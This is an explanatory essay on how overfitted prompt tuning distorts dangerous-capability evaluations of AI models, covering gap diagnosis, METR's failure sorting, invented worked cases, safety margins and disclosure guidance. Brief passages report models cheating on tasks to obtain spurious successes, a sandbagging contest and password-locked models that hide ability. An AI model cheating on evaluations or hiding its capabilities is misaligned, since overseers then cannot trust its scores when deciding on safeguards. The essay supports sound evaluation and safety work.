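Their remedy is a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. For each candidate, it compares the tuning score with the holdout score. If the two are close, the program returns only the tuning score, which the analyst already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns about the holdout set mainly when she has overfitted, and the noise keeps her from learning much about individual items.

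This works for large holdout sets, where a small amount of noise is enough. In a set of eight, each item is worth 12.5 percentage points, and noise large enough to hide a one-item change would also hide most real gains. An evaluator with so few items does better to score her final prompt on them once, and to treat them as tuning items if she changes anything afterwards.

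## Telling overfitting from other causes of a gap

A fitted prompt can score lower on the evaluation items than on the tuning items for reasons other than overfitting. The evaluation items may be harder or involve a different kind of task, or the two sets may differ by chance. The evaluator needs to know the cause before she acts, because overfitting calls for a less specialized prompt or more tuning items, while a prompt that merely faces harder items needs no change.

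### The order of the tests

| Step | Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faulty tasks or scoring | Read the failed runs | Missing files, or correct answers that the scoring program rejected |
| 2 | Chance | Compare the gap with its standard error | The gap is less than about two standard errors |
| 3 | Harder evaluation items | Run the baseline prompt on both sets | The baseline score drops about as much as the fitted one |
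| 4 | A different kind of task | Compare scores within each kind, and try new items like the tuning items | The prompt does well on new items like the tuning items |
| 5 | Overfitting | Try a less fitted prompt, and refit on other examples | The less fitted prompt has a much smaller gap |

The check for faults comes first because faults distort every later comparison. The second and third tests take little extra work, since the evaluator has usually already run the baseline prompt to calculate the elicitation gain. The last two may need new items or new fits.

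A gap of less than two standard errors doesn't rule out overfitting, because even a large gap can fall below that threshold when the set is small. Repeated runs help a little, because success on a task can vary widely between runs. METR found this variation with the same agent and the same instructions, even at the setting meant to remove randomness from the model's answers.

For the third test, subtract the baseline's drop from the fitted prompt's drop:

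$$\text{excess gap} = [S(\hat{p}, T) - S(\hat{p}, E)] - [S(p_0, T) - S(p_0, E)]$$

The excess gap is the tuned prompt's gain over the baseline prompt on the tuning set minus its gain on the evaluation set. If both prompts score 15 points lower on the evaluation set than on the tuning set, the excess gap is zero and a difference in difficulty is the likely explanation. The test fails when the baseline solves almost nothing in either set, because its score then has no room to drop. In that case, a decent handwritten prompt is a better comparison.

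A gap caused by a change in the kind of task is harder to tell apart from overfitting, since both can leave the baseline unaffected. Testing on new items from the same source as the tuning items distinguishes the two. A prompt that has overfitted to individual items will do badly on the new items, while a prompt that suits only one kind of task will do well on them but fail on other kinds, as TextGrad's prompts did on larger puzzles. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that improvements tuned on METR's general tasks had not carried over well to AI research tasks. METR also had no separate tuning set for the research tasks, so it did less elicitation on them, which avoided fitting to the test but increased the risk of under-elicitation.

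### How METR sorts failures

METR's 2024 guidelines describe a more detailed procedure for agents. The evaluator first gives the model basic tools and trains it to follow instructions. She then improves the agent on a dev suite (the tuning set) and sorts its failures into three types.

| Type | Meaning | Example | On the dev suite | On the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | One easy fix works on nearly all tasks | The agent waits for a human to approve its plan | Fix it | Fix it |
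| Real | There is no obvious fix | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it | Leave it |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix for this task may hurt on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Fix it without overfitting, or decide to patch it everywhere | Leave it, unless she decided earlier to patch it |

When a spurious failure comes from the model's habits, an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct it. The failure should also recur in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit, but one that errs in both directions may just be poor at judging difficulty.

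The evaluator works on the dev suite until she has fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new causes keep appearing, she may stop after dealing with the five most important ones. To limit overfitting, METR suggests making a further set of training tasks for this work, so that the dev suite stays useful as a check.

A much higher dev score is a stronger sign of overfitting if the agent also fails in different ways on the two suites. Harder tasks should mostly produce more of the same failures, while a narrow rule can produce new ones, such as searching the wrong folder until the budget runs out. An unfamiliar kind of task can also produce new failures, so they don't prove overfitting on their own.

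METR recommends also testing a less fitted agent. If that agent does better on the test suite, the extra fitting lowered the score and the evaluator has under-elicited the model. If it does worse, the extra fitting helped despite the gap. The comparison is easiest if the evaluator saves intermediate versions as she works and decides which one to test before she sees any test results.

Besides lacking experimental support for this sorting, METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way when it published the guidelines.

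METR later sorted GPT-4o's failures this way. Annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR classified 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. Because about half the failures fell in the spurious group, the final score depends heavily on these judgments. METR acknowledges that misclassified failures can bias the result in either direction.

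### Whether repairs on the test suite cause leakage

Repairing failures on the test suite can break the rule against changing anything after seeing the evaluation results, depending on the repair. Restoring a missing file changes the task but not the prompt, whereas adding a hint to the prompt after reading a failed run passes information from the test suite into the elicitation. METR requires that a spurious failure have a nearly universal fix, which limits this leakage, but the evaluator decides what counts as nearly universal.

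Repairs can also inflate the score without any leakage, because a repaired run gets a second attempt. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task has a 51% chance of solving it at least once in two independent attempts. If the evaluator reruns only the failures, the score tends to rise even when the repair does nothing.

In a small experiment in METR's GPT-4o evaluation, researchers chose ten failed runs in which the agent had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion. They went back to that point, generated several possible next actions and continued with the first one that didn't contain the mistake. The agent then succeeded in four of the ten runs. METR took this as additional evidence that more elicitation could overcome some of the failures, but the experiment didn't include second attempts without this correction for comparison, so some of the four might have succeeded anyway.

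As a safeguard, METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts of the test runs and check that each run counted as a failure has an explanation and that the evaluator had a valid reason not to fix it. For example, the evaluator may have tried and failed to fix the same real failure on the dev suite. This review mainly prevents evaluators from making a model look weaker than it is. It does less to prevent inflated scores, because METR's checks cover the runs that still count as failures, not the ones that became successes.

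An evaluator can close this gap by also asking the reviewer to approve each repair, preferably before anyone knows whether it changes the score. She should apply the repair to every prompt she compares and rerun all the affected tasks, including those the agent had solved.

### METR's more recent practice

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 kept such corrections out of the main result. METR now usually reports a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and identified seven faulty tasks. The main estimate, which still included these tasks, was 2 hours 42 minutes. Without them, it was 3 hours 28 minutes.

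METR called this correction "highly biased" because it had looked for faults only in failed runs. Removing the seven tasks also raised GPT-5's time horizon by the same proportion, about 28%, so the faults had little effect on the comparison between the two models.

Successes can also be spurious if a model cheats. In the same evaluation, METR confirmed cheating in 14 of 385 runs and counted those runs as failures. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR also believes that an agent's prompts and a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats. An automatic optimizer could therefore select a prompt that encourages cheating, and the gap would then partly reflect how many tasks in each set a model can cheat on.

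METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI optimize for their own models. METR had not optimized its scaffolds for any model family, yet neither Claude Code nor Codex gave a significantly longer time horizon. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes offered further help to a user who wasn't there, which suggests that software designed for conversations is less suited to unattended tests.

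METR looked for technical faults only where the specialized scaffolds did much worse than its own, and rescored some correct answers that the scoring program had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks. This search favored the specialized scaffolds, so it can't explain why they didn't outperform METR's.

### Measuring elicitation on fresh tasks

An evaluator may doubt that her improvements work beyond the tasks that inspired them, even when there is no gap to diagnose. METR (2024) checked its improvements on 195 new tasks. It had added tools to a simple GPT-4 agent, changed the prompts and trained a second model to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step.

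The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, with a margin of about 6 points on each figure, and the increase was not statistically significant. OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had raised the rate much more, from 5% to 30% with the simple agent. METR saw this as some evidence that dramatic gains are hard to achieve once a model has been competently trained for agent tasks, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

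Using fresh tasks keeps overfitting from inflating the 8-point estimate, but it doesn't explain why the estimate is small. The improvements may have been too specific to the older tasks, or they may have helped little anywhere. The gain on the older tasks would help distinguish these explanations. METR had also chosen some groups of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent solve at least one of them, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents.

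### Control experiments

If the basic tests leave the cause unclear, the evaluator can run further controls.

**Refitting on other examples.** She draws several tuning sets of the same size, fits a prompt to each and scores all the prompts on the same evaluation items. If the scores vary by more than chance would explain, the result is unstable. Some optimizers give widely varying results even with the same examples, as OPRO did on chart questions, so she should also repeat the fit on one set.

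**Varying the number of examples.** She fits prompts to 5, 10, 20 and 40 examples, averaging over several draws at each size. These invented results show two patterns:

| Examples | Overfitting: tuning score | Overfitting: evaluation score | Harder items: tuning score | Harder items: evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 42% | 82% | 58% |
| 10 | 91% | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 62% | 80% | 60% |
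| 40 | 80% | 70% | 80% | 60% |

Overfitting usually shrinks as the number of examples grows, because a narrow rule is less likely to fit all of them. A gap that stays near 20 points as examples are added suggests that the two sets differ in difficulty or kind.

If the fitted prompt does worse on paraphrases of the tuning items and the baseline doesn't, the fitting relied on the items' original wording. If both do worse, the model may have memorized the originals in training, or the paraphrases may be faulty. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) used paraphrases to look for memorization of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. DeepSeek-V3 scored about the same on the paraphrased questions and around 10% higher on 18 questions that GPQA's creators had never published. METR concluded that memorization was unlikely to explain the model's score. With only 18 questions, a score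 near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points.

A prompt can pass the rewording test and still be overfitted. The rule about choosing the mail server would work just as well on paraphrases of the same 12 logs.

To test for overfitting, an evaluator can replace the right answers with random ones and repeat the whole fitting procedure. A high tuning score must then come from memorization or lucky selection. With random labels, the best of 20 prompts on 30 yes-or-no items would score about 67%, and a soft prompt might reach 100%. If the method scores nearly as well with random labels as with the real ones, the real tuning score is weak evidence of performance on new items. The control shows only what the method can memorize, which doesn't rule out real improvement. Models fine-tuned on a few long demonstrations memorized them and still improved on new problems.

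METR recommends running the whole evaluation procedure on a reference model of known ability, such as GPT-4 when it wrote the advice, and checking that the score is reasonable. An unexpectedly low score points to a problem with the tasks or the elicitation. A password-locked model is a stricter test, because the evaluator knows how much ability it hides.

### An invented case

An evaluator has 80 hacking tasks in which the model must find a secret string. She uses 40 for tuning and 40 for evaluation. An automatic optimizer rewrites the prompt for 12 rounds, and she saves the version from round 3 for comparison before she looks at any evaluation results. The final prompt solves 34 tuning tasks but only 16 evaluation tasks, a gap of 45 percentage points.

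She reads the failed runs and finds that four evaluation tasks were impossible because a file was missing. She restores the file and reruns those four tasks with every prompt. Since no prompt could have solved them before, the rerun doesn't give any prompt an unfair second chance.

| Prompt | Tuning set (40 tasks) | Evaluation set after the repair (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 correct, 40% | 15 correct, 37.5% |
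| Round 3 | 27 correct, 67.5% | 26 correct, 65% |
| Final, round 12 | 34 correct, 85% | 18 correct, 45% |

The final prompt's gap is now 40 points. Its standard error is 9.7 points, so ordinary sampling error is a poor explanation.

The baseline drops by only 2.5 points, which leaves an excess gap of 37.5. To estimate the uncertainty in that figure, she compares the final prompt with the baseline task by task, and finds 19 recoveries and one regression on the tuning set, and nine recoveries and six regressions on the evaluation set. The standard errors of the two gains are 8.6 and 9.6 points, or 12.9 combined. The 95% interval for the excess gap runs from about 12 to 63 points, so harder evaluation tasks probably don't account for the whole gap.

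Next she compares the kinds of task. The tuning set happens to contain more website tasks, which are easier for the final prompt.

| Kind of task | Final prompt, tuning set | Final prompt, evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | 27 of 30 (90%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Encrypted files | 7 of 10 (70%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |

If the prompt had scored as well on each kind as it did in tuning, it would have scored 80% on the evaluation set, so the different mix explains 5 of the 40 points. The score still falls by 35 points within each kind.

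The evaluation tasks could differ in some way that these two categories miss, so she also runs five-fold cross-validation within the tuning set. The refitted prompts solve 84% of the tasks used to fit them, but only 21 of the 40 left-out tasks, or 52.5%. The score drops sharply even on new tasks from the same source, which points to overfitting.

Finally, she compares the last two rows of the first table. On the evaluation set, ten tasks were solved only with the round 3 prompt and two only with the final prompt. A split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time if the prompts were equally good. The transcripts suggest that the cause is a rule the optimizer added in round 7, which told the agent to search the backup folder first. In nine of the final prompt's 22 failures, the agent kept searching there until its budget ran out. This did not happen in any of the six tuning failures.

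She concludes that overfitting caused most of the gap and probably lowered the evaluation score, by an estimated 20 points. The model's ability on these tasks is likely closer to 65% than 45%. The 65% may be slightly too high because she is favoring the higher of two evaluation scores. She should confirm it on new tasks if she can get them.

### Small gaps and missed capabilities

If this evaluator had used a plain prompt and tuned nothing, the gap would have been 2.5 points, but she would have missed more than a quarter of the tasks that the model could solve. An untuned prompt can't overfit, and its scores on the two sets can agree closely because the model fails for the same avoidable reason on both.

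DeepSeek-V3 was sensitive to this kind of weak elicitation. METR's basic scaffold worked well for most leading models but failed to bring out DeepSeek-V3's abilities. The model performed significantly better with a more complicated scaffold that had it make a plan, propose several actions and rate them before acting. With the basic scaffold, dev and test scores could have matched closely even though the elicitation was weak.

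A fitted prompt can also have a small gap if both sets share a peculiarity, such as intruders who nearly always enter through the mail server. Cheating that works equally well on both sets leaves no gap.

Only further elicitation can show how much capability a test missed, and even that can't prove that none remains. METR noticeably improved DeepSeek-R1's performance on the dev suite in less than a week, and still thought that better scaffolding or further training might improve it more. METR's guidelines suggest having another team try to improve the result. If that team soon gets a much higher score on the test suite, the first evaluation under-elicited the model, even if the gap between its dev and test scores was small.

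## Reporting a dangerous-capability score after elicitation

After working out why the tuning and evaluation scores differ, an evaluator still has to report a result that someone else can act on. For a dangerous capability, the developer compares that result with a threshold to decide whether the model needs safeguards, such as monitoring, restricted access and tighter security for its weights.

### What each error costs

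An inflated score can lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, which Shah and colleagues note are often costly and can restrict beneficial uses or slow development. An overfitted prompt or weak elicitation can hide that a model has crossed the threshold, and this error is hardest to correct when the developer publishes the weights. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that such releases are often irreversible in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations.

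A simple calculation weighs the two errors. Let $q$ be the probability that the model's true success rate is at or above the threshold. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and $C$ the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when $qL > (1-q)C$, which gives

$$q > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If missing a capability would be nine times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the developer should add safeguards whenever $q$ is above 10%. Nobody can estimate precisely how bad either mistake would be, but the rule lets a developer be very cautious without anyone exaggerating the score.

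### The case for accepting overestimates

A dangerous-capability score doesn't describe what a criminal could do if it came from luck or from rules that fit only the tuning tasks. An evaluator might report the best score she saw on any set of tasks because a criminal would also keep his best prompt, but his prompt has to work on new targets. The score is misleading even though some inflation can look harmless, given that a missed capability may do far more harm than an unnecessary safeguard.

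Inflation also makes scores harder to compare, because it depends on how the evaluator chose the prompt. Picking the best of 20 equally good prompts by their scores on 30 items inflates the result by about 17 points if their errors are independent, while using a single prompt chosen in advance doesn't inflate it. Two equally capable models could therefore appear about 17 points apart because the evaluator tried more prompts on one of them.

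An inflated score can also distort trends. Suppose three successive models truly solve 20%, 30% and 40% of the tasks, but the evaluator reports 47% for the second. The capability then seems to have peaked when it is still rising by 10 points per model. Shah and colleagues expect developers to prepare safeguards according to forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold, so an overestimate for one model could leave a developer unprepared for a later one.

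Evaluators can compare models fairly using different prompts, since a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators to score every model's answers by the same criteria, but lets them vary the prompts when they want each model's best performance. The evaluator could give each model the same search budget and held-out tasks.

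An evaluator worried about missing a capability should put more work into elicitation but still score the model on new tasks. Better elicitation raises that score because the model solves more of the new tasks.

### How much elicitation is enough

Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind in April 2025, want the score to represent what a motivated bad actor could probably get out of the model. They say the evaluator should match the fine-tuning, prompting and extra computing time that such a person would use. The evaluator could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but they think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. They conclude that the appropriate amount of effort "remains an open question".

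What a dangerous-capability score shows depends partly on the attacker. AISI notes that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A result from a plain prompt may show what a novice could do, while a result from fine-tuning is closer to what someone with stolen weights could do. An evaluator can make her result more useful by stating which attacker she had in mind.

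The amount of effort put into elicitation can greatly change the score. Shah and colleagues cite a case where tool use, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved performance on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, by a factor of up to 20. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes Project Naptime, whose new scaffolding let a model exploit 71% of the vulnerabilities in a test on the first attempt and 100% over several attempts. The extra attempts account for the whole difference, so an evaluator should use the 100% figure only if the threshold also allows for retries.

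The paper concludes that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because there is no principled way to tell whether the elicitation was optimal. A confidence interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but still not for the possibility that an untried prompt would work better.

### A score near a 50% threshold

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs safeguards if it can solve at least 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. The evaluator has 90 tasks. She compares 24 prompts on 50 of them, picks the best prompt and tests it once on the other 40, along with a plain prompt.

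| Prompt | Tuning set (50 tasks) | Evaluation set (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 18 correct, 36% | 14 correct, 35% |
| Fitted | 31 correct, 62% | 19 correct, 47.5% |

The model would appear to have crossed the threshold if she reported only the 62%, and to be safely below it if she reported only the 47.5%. The 95% interval for the evaluation score runs from about 32% to 63%, so the data are compatible with a success rate on either side of 50%.

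She also can't be sure that the prompt overfitted. The gap of 14.5 points has a standard error of about 10.5, so it could be due to chance. She could write:

> With the fitted prompt, the model solved 19 of 40 evaluation tasks (47.5%; 95% interval 32% to 63%) and 31 of 50 tuning tasks (62%). With a plain prompt, it solved 14 of the evaluation tasks (35%). The fitted prompt scored highest of 24 prompts on the tuning tasks and was chosen without using the evaluation tasks. These results do not rule out a success rate of 50% or more on tasks of this kind. Fine-tuning, which this evaluation did not include, might raise the rate further.

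If all success rates were equally likely before the test, 19 successes in 40 tasks give a 38% probability that the true rate is at least 50%. Under the cost rule, the developer should add safeguards if a missed capability would cost more than about 1.65 times as much as unnecessary safeguards. The 38% applies only to this prompt, and allowing for better elicitation would raise it.

Collecting more evaluation tasks is unlikely to settle such a close case. If the true rate were 47.5%, the evaluator would need about 3,100 tasks for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 50%.

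She should also report how results varied between runs. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The same agent often got different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. The comment recommends running each task several times and reporting the variation for each task as well as the average.

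Two models with the same average score on a single attempt can perform differently when an attacker can retry. A model that always solves the same 19 of the 40 tasks will still solve only those 19 after five attempts at each, while a model with a 47.5% chance on every task will solve about 96% of them at least once in five independent attempts.

### What a safety margin adds

With a *safety margin*, the developer acts before the measured score reaches the level considered dangerous. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities, suggests conservative thresholds as one way to compensate for weak elicitation. If the developer in the example had decided to act at 40%, the score of 47.5% would have triggered safeguards.

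The margin has to cover sampling error and the possibility of better elicitation. To cover sampling error, the developer can require the whole 95% interval to lie below 50%. If better elicitation might add 10 points, the developer can require the interval to lie below 40%. The table shows the highest scores that would pass, using the Wilson interval.

| Evaluation tasks | Interval must lie below 50% | Interval must lie below 40% |
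|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13 correct, 32.5% | 9 correct, 22.5% |
| 100 | 40 correct, 40% | 30 correct, 30% |
| 400 | 180 correct, 45% | 140 correct, 35% |

The stricter rule triggers more unnecessary safeguards when the evaluation set is small. A model with a true success rate of 30% would trigger safeguards about 80% of the time with 40 tasks, but only about 1% of the time with 400. A developer that wants fewer unnecessary safeguards therefore has a reason to use more tasks.

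The 10-point allowance is an assumption. METR's improvements to a GPT-4 agent added about 8 points on fresh tasks, but Project Naptime's success suggests that the right allowance can be far larger. The evaluator should keep the margin separate from the score. If she rounds the score up and the developer then adds a margin, nobody will know how cautious the final decision is.

Shah and colleagues explain that evaluations can't run constantly, so a model might cross a threshold between two tests. Developers therefore also choose a buffer, measured in months or in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. They then look for a test result indicating that the model is still at least that far from the threshold. The buffer depends on the trend from one model to the next, so an inflated score for one model can make it too short or too long.

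### What current guidance asks evaluators to disclose

The Network's 2026 guide addresses overfitting most directly, naming it as one way elicitation can misestimate a model. The guide asks evaluators to split their data and explain the split. It also asks them to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including settings they discarded. It recommends labeling every log as a debugging, development or final test run, which would let an outsider check how often the evaluator used the final test set. It does not specifically ask evaluators to report the tuning score beside the final one, and interpreting results is outside its scope.

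In its summary of its elicitation protocol, AISI calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and a chosen type of analysis. It also addresses data leakage and distribution shift between training and test data. AISI's researchers share both positive and negative results with one another, mainly to avoid duplicating work. These internal reports would also show how many approaches a team tried before one succeeded. In the summary, AISI doesn't mention overfitting by name or ask for public reports to include the number of attempts. The Network refers evaluators to AISI's protocol for more detail on splitting the data.

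NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft guideline AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The Network's guide, from July, still linked to that draft. According to the Princeton comment, the draft covers documenting test settings, estimating uncertainty and qualifying claims. It suggests reporting results for individual items and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the effect of prompt format. Neither NIST's announcement nor the Princeton comment mentions overfitted elicitation.

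McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM in consultation with 23 experts. Its checklist covers the model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the results. It also covers results under alternative test conditions, which could show the difference between a plain prompt and a fitted one. But it doesn't cover which items the evaluator used for tuning or how many configurations she tried, so a developer could describe its final prompt in detail and leave out the ones it rejected.

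McCaslin and colleagues mention overfitting in another context, citing evidence that companies have tested several variants of a model and overfitted to particular benchmarks. They warn that similar problems could arise in safety testing. The incentive there would often be reversed, because a developer may prefer a low score on a dangerous capability. The developer could get a low score by stopping elicitation early, and a rule against inflated scores would not prevent this.

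The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI states its requirements more broadly. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires *internal validity* (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), *external validity* (the result holds in real-world conditions) and *reproducibility* (others can obtain the same result). Presenting a tuning score as performance on new tasks would undermine validity, but the Network's brief description doesn't mention overfitting or data splits.

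### Committing to a plan in advance

*Preregistration* means writing down the plan for a study before collecting the results. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes it for AI evaluations, partly to expose selective reporting. Evaluators would publish their goals, design and analysis plan, then explain any departures from them. They could still revise the plan, but readers would see what had changed.

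The evaluator can preregister the data split, the search budget, the rule for choosing the winning prompt and the score that would trigger safeguards, though not the exact prompt that the search will find. She can also commit to testing only one fitted prompt on the evaluation set. McCaslin and colleagues similarly want reports to state which results would show that the developer's conclusion was wrong, and whether the evaluator preregistered those criteria.

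Preregistration alone doesn't prevent overfitting. An evaluator could announce that she will tune and score on the same 40 tasks, follow her plan exactly and still report an inflated result. Carro and colleagues justify their proposal mainly by the dangers of selective reporting and poor planning, so an elicitation plan also needs an explicit rule on data splits.

### What developers disclose

Carro and colleagues examined recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models, from some of the largest developers. The cards gave very little information about why the developers chose particular benchmarks, whether they had left out results from other benchmarks, or whether the test data overlapped with the training data. The main reason developers gave for choosing a benchmark was its popularity.

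McCaslin and colleagues found that many reports omit basic details of the method, so readers may not be able to tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability, weak elicitation or active safeguards. In its report on the o3 model, for example, OpenAI used a version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, that it had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change may have made the test more realistic, but outsiders can't compare the scores properly unless the developer documents such changes well.

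McCaslin and colleagues note that models sometimes score higher with their safeguards than without them, perhaps because the extra training that makes a model answer every request also harms its performance. Developers should therefore report both scores.

These criticisms do not establish how often system cards identify the tuning items, give both scores or count the configurations tried. Some research reports disclose such choices. METR stated that it had no separate tuning set for the AI research tasks in its DeepSeek-R1 evaluation. The researchers in the sandbagging contest disclosed that they had used the evaluation itself to choose the number of training passes. These disclosures let readers judge whether each score is more likely to be too high or too low.

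Weak elicitation also carries over into academic papers' claims about what AI can do, a problem *Frontier Lag* calls the *publication elicitation gap*. Publication delays and limited access to models may affect this gap too.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Some details of elicitation are dangerous to publish, since a prompt that draws out a harmful capability would also help a criminal. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government's ISED, recommends openness by default but different levels of detail for the public, trusted institutions and the developer. It also recommends keeping part of a test set private so that developers can't train on it. The post covers uncertainty, test settings and conflicts of interest, but not which items the evaluator used for tuning.

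An evaluator can disclose most of the information about overfitting without revealing the prompt. The size of each set, the two scores and the number of prompts tried would give an attacker little help. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing the sensitive parts to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* also recommends an independent review of the elicitation report and the transcripts of individual runs.

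### A checklist for the report

A report on a dangerous-capability score should state:

- the model version, the date of the test and which safeguards were active;
- how many items the evaluator used for tuning and for evaluation, and how she divided them;
- how many configurations she tried, how she chose among them and how often she used the evaluation set;
- the fitted prompt's scores on both sets, and the baseline's score on the same evaluation items;
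- the number of runs, the variation between them and a confidence interval for the evaluation score;
- any tasks or scores that she corrected after seeing results;
- the kind of attacker she had in mind, and the elicitation methods she did not try;
- the threshold, the safety margin and the decision rule, and whether she set them before the test;
- who reviewed the work, and any ties between the evaluator and the developer.
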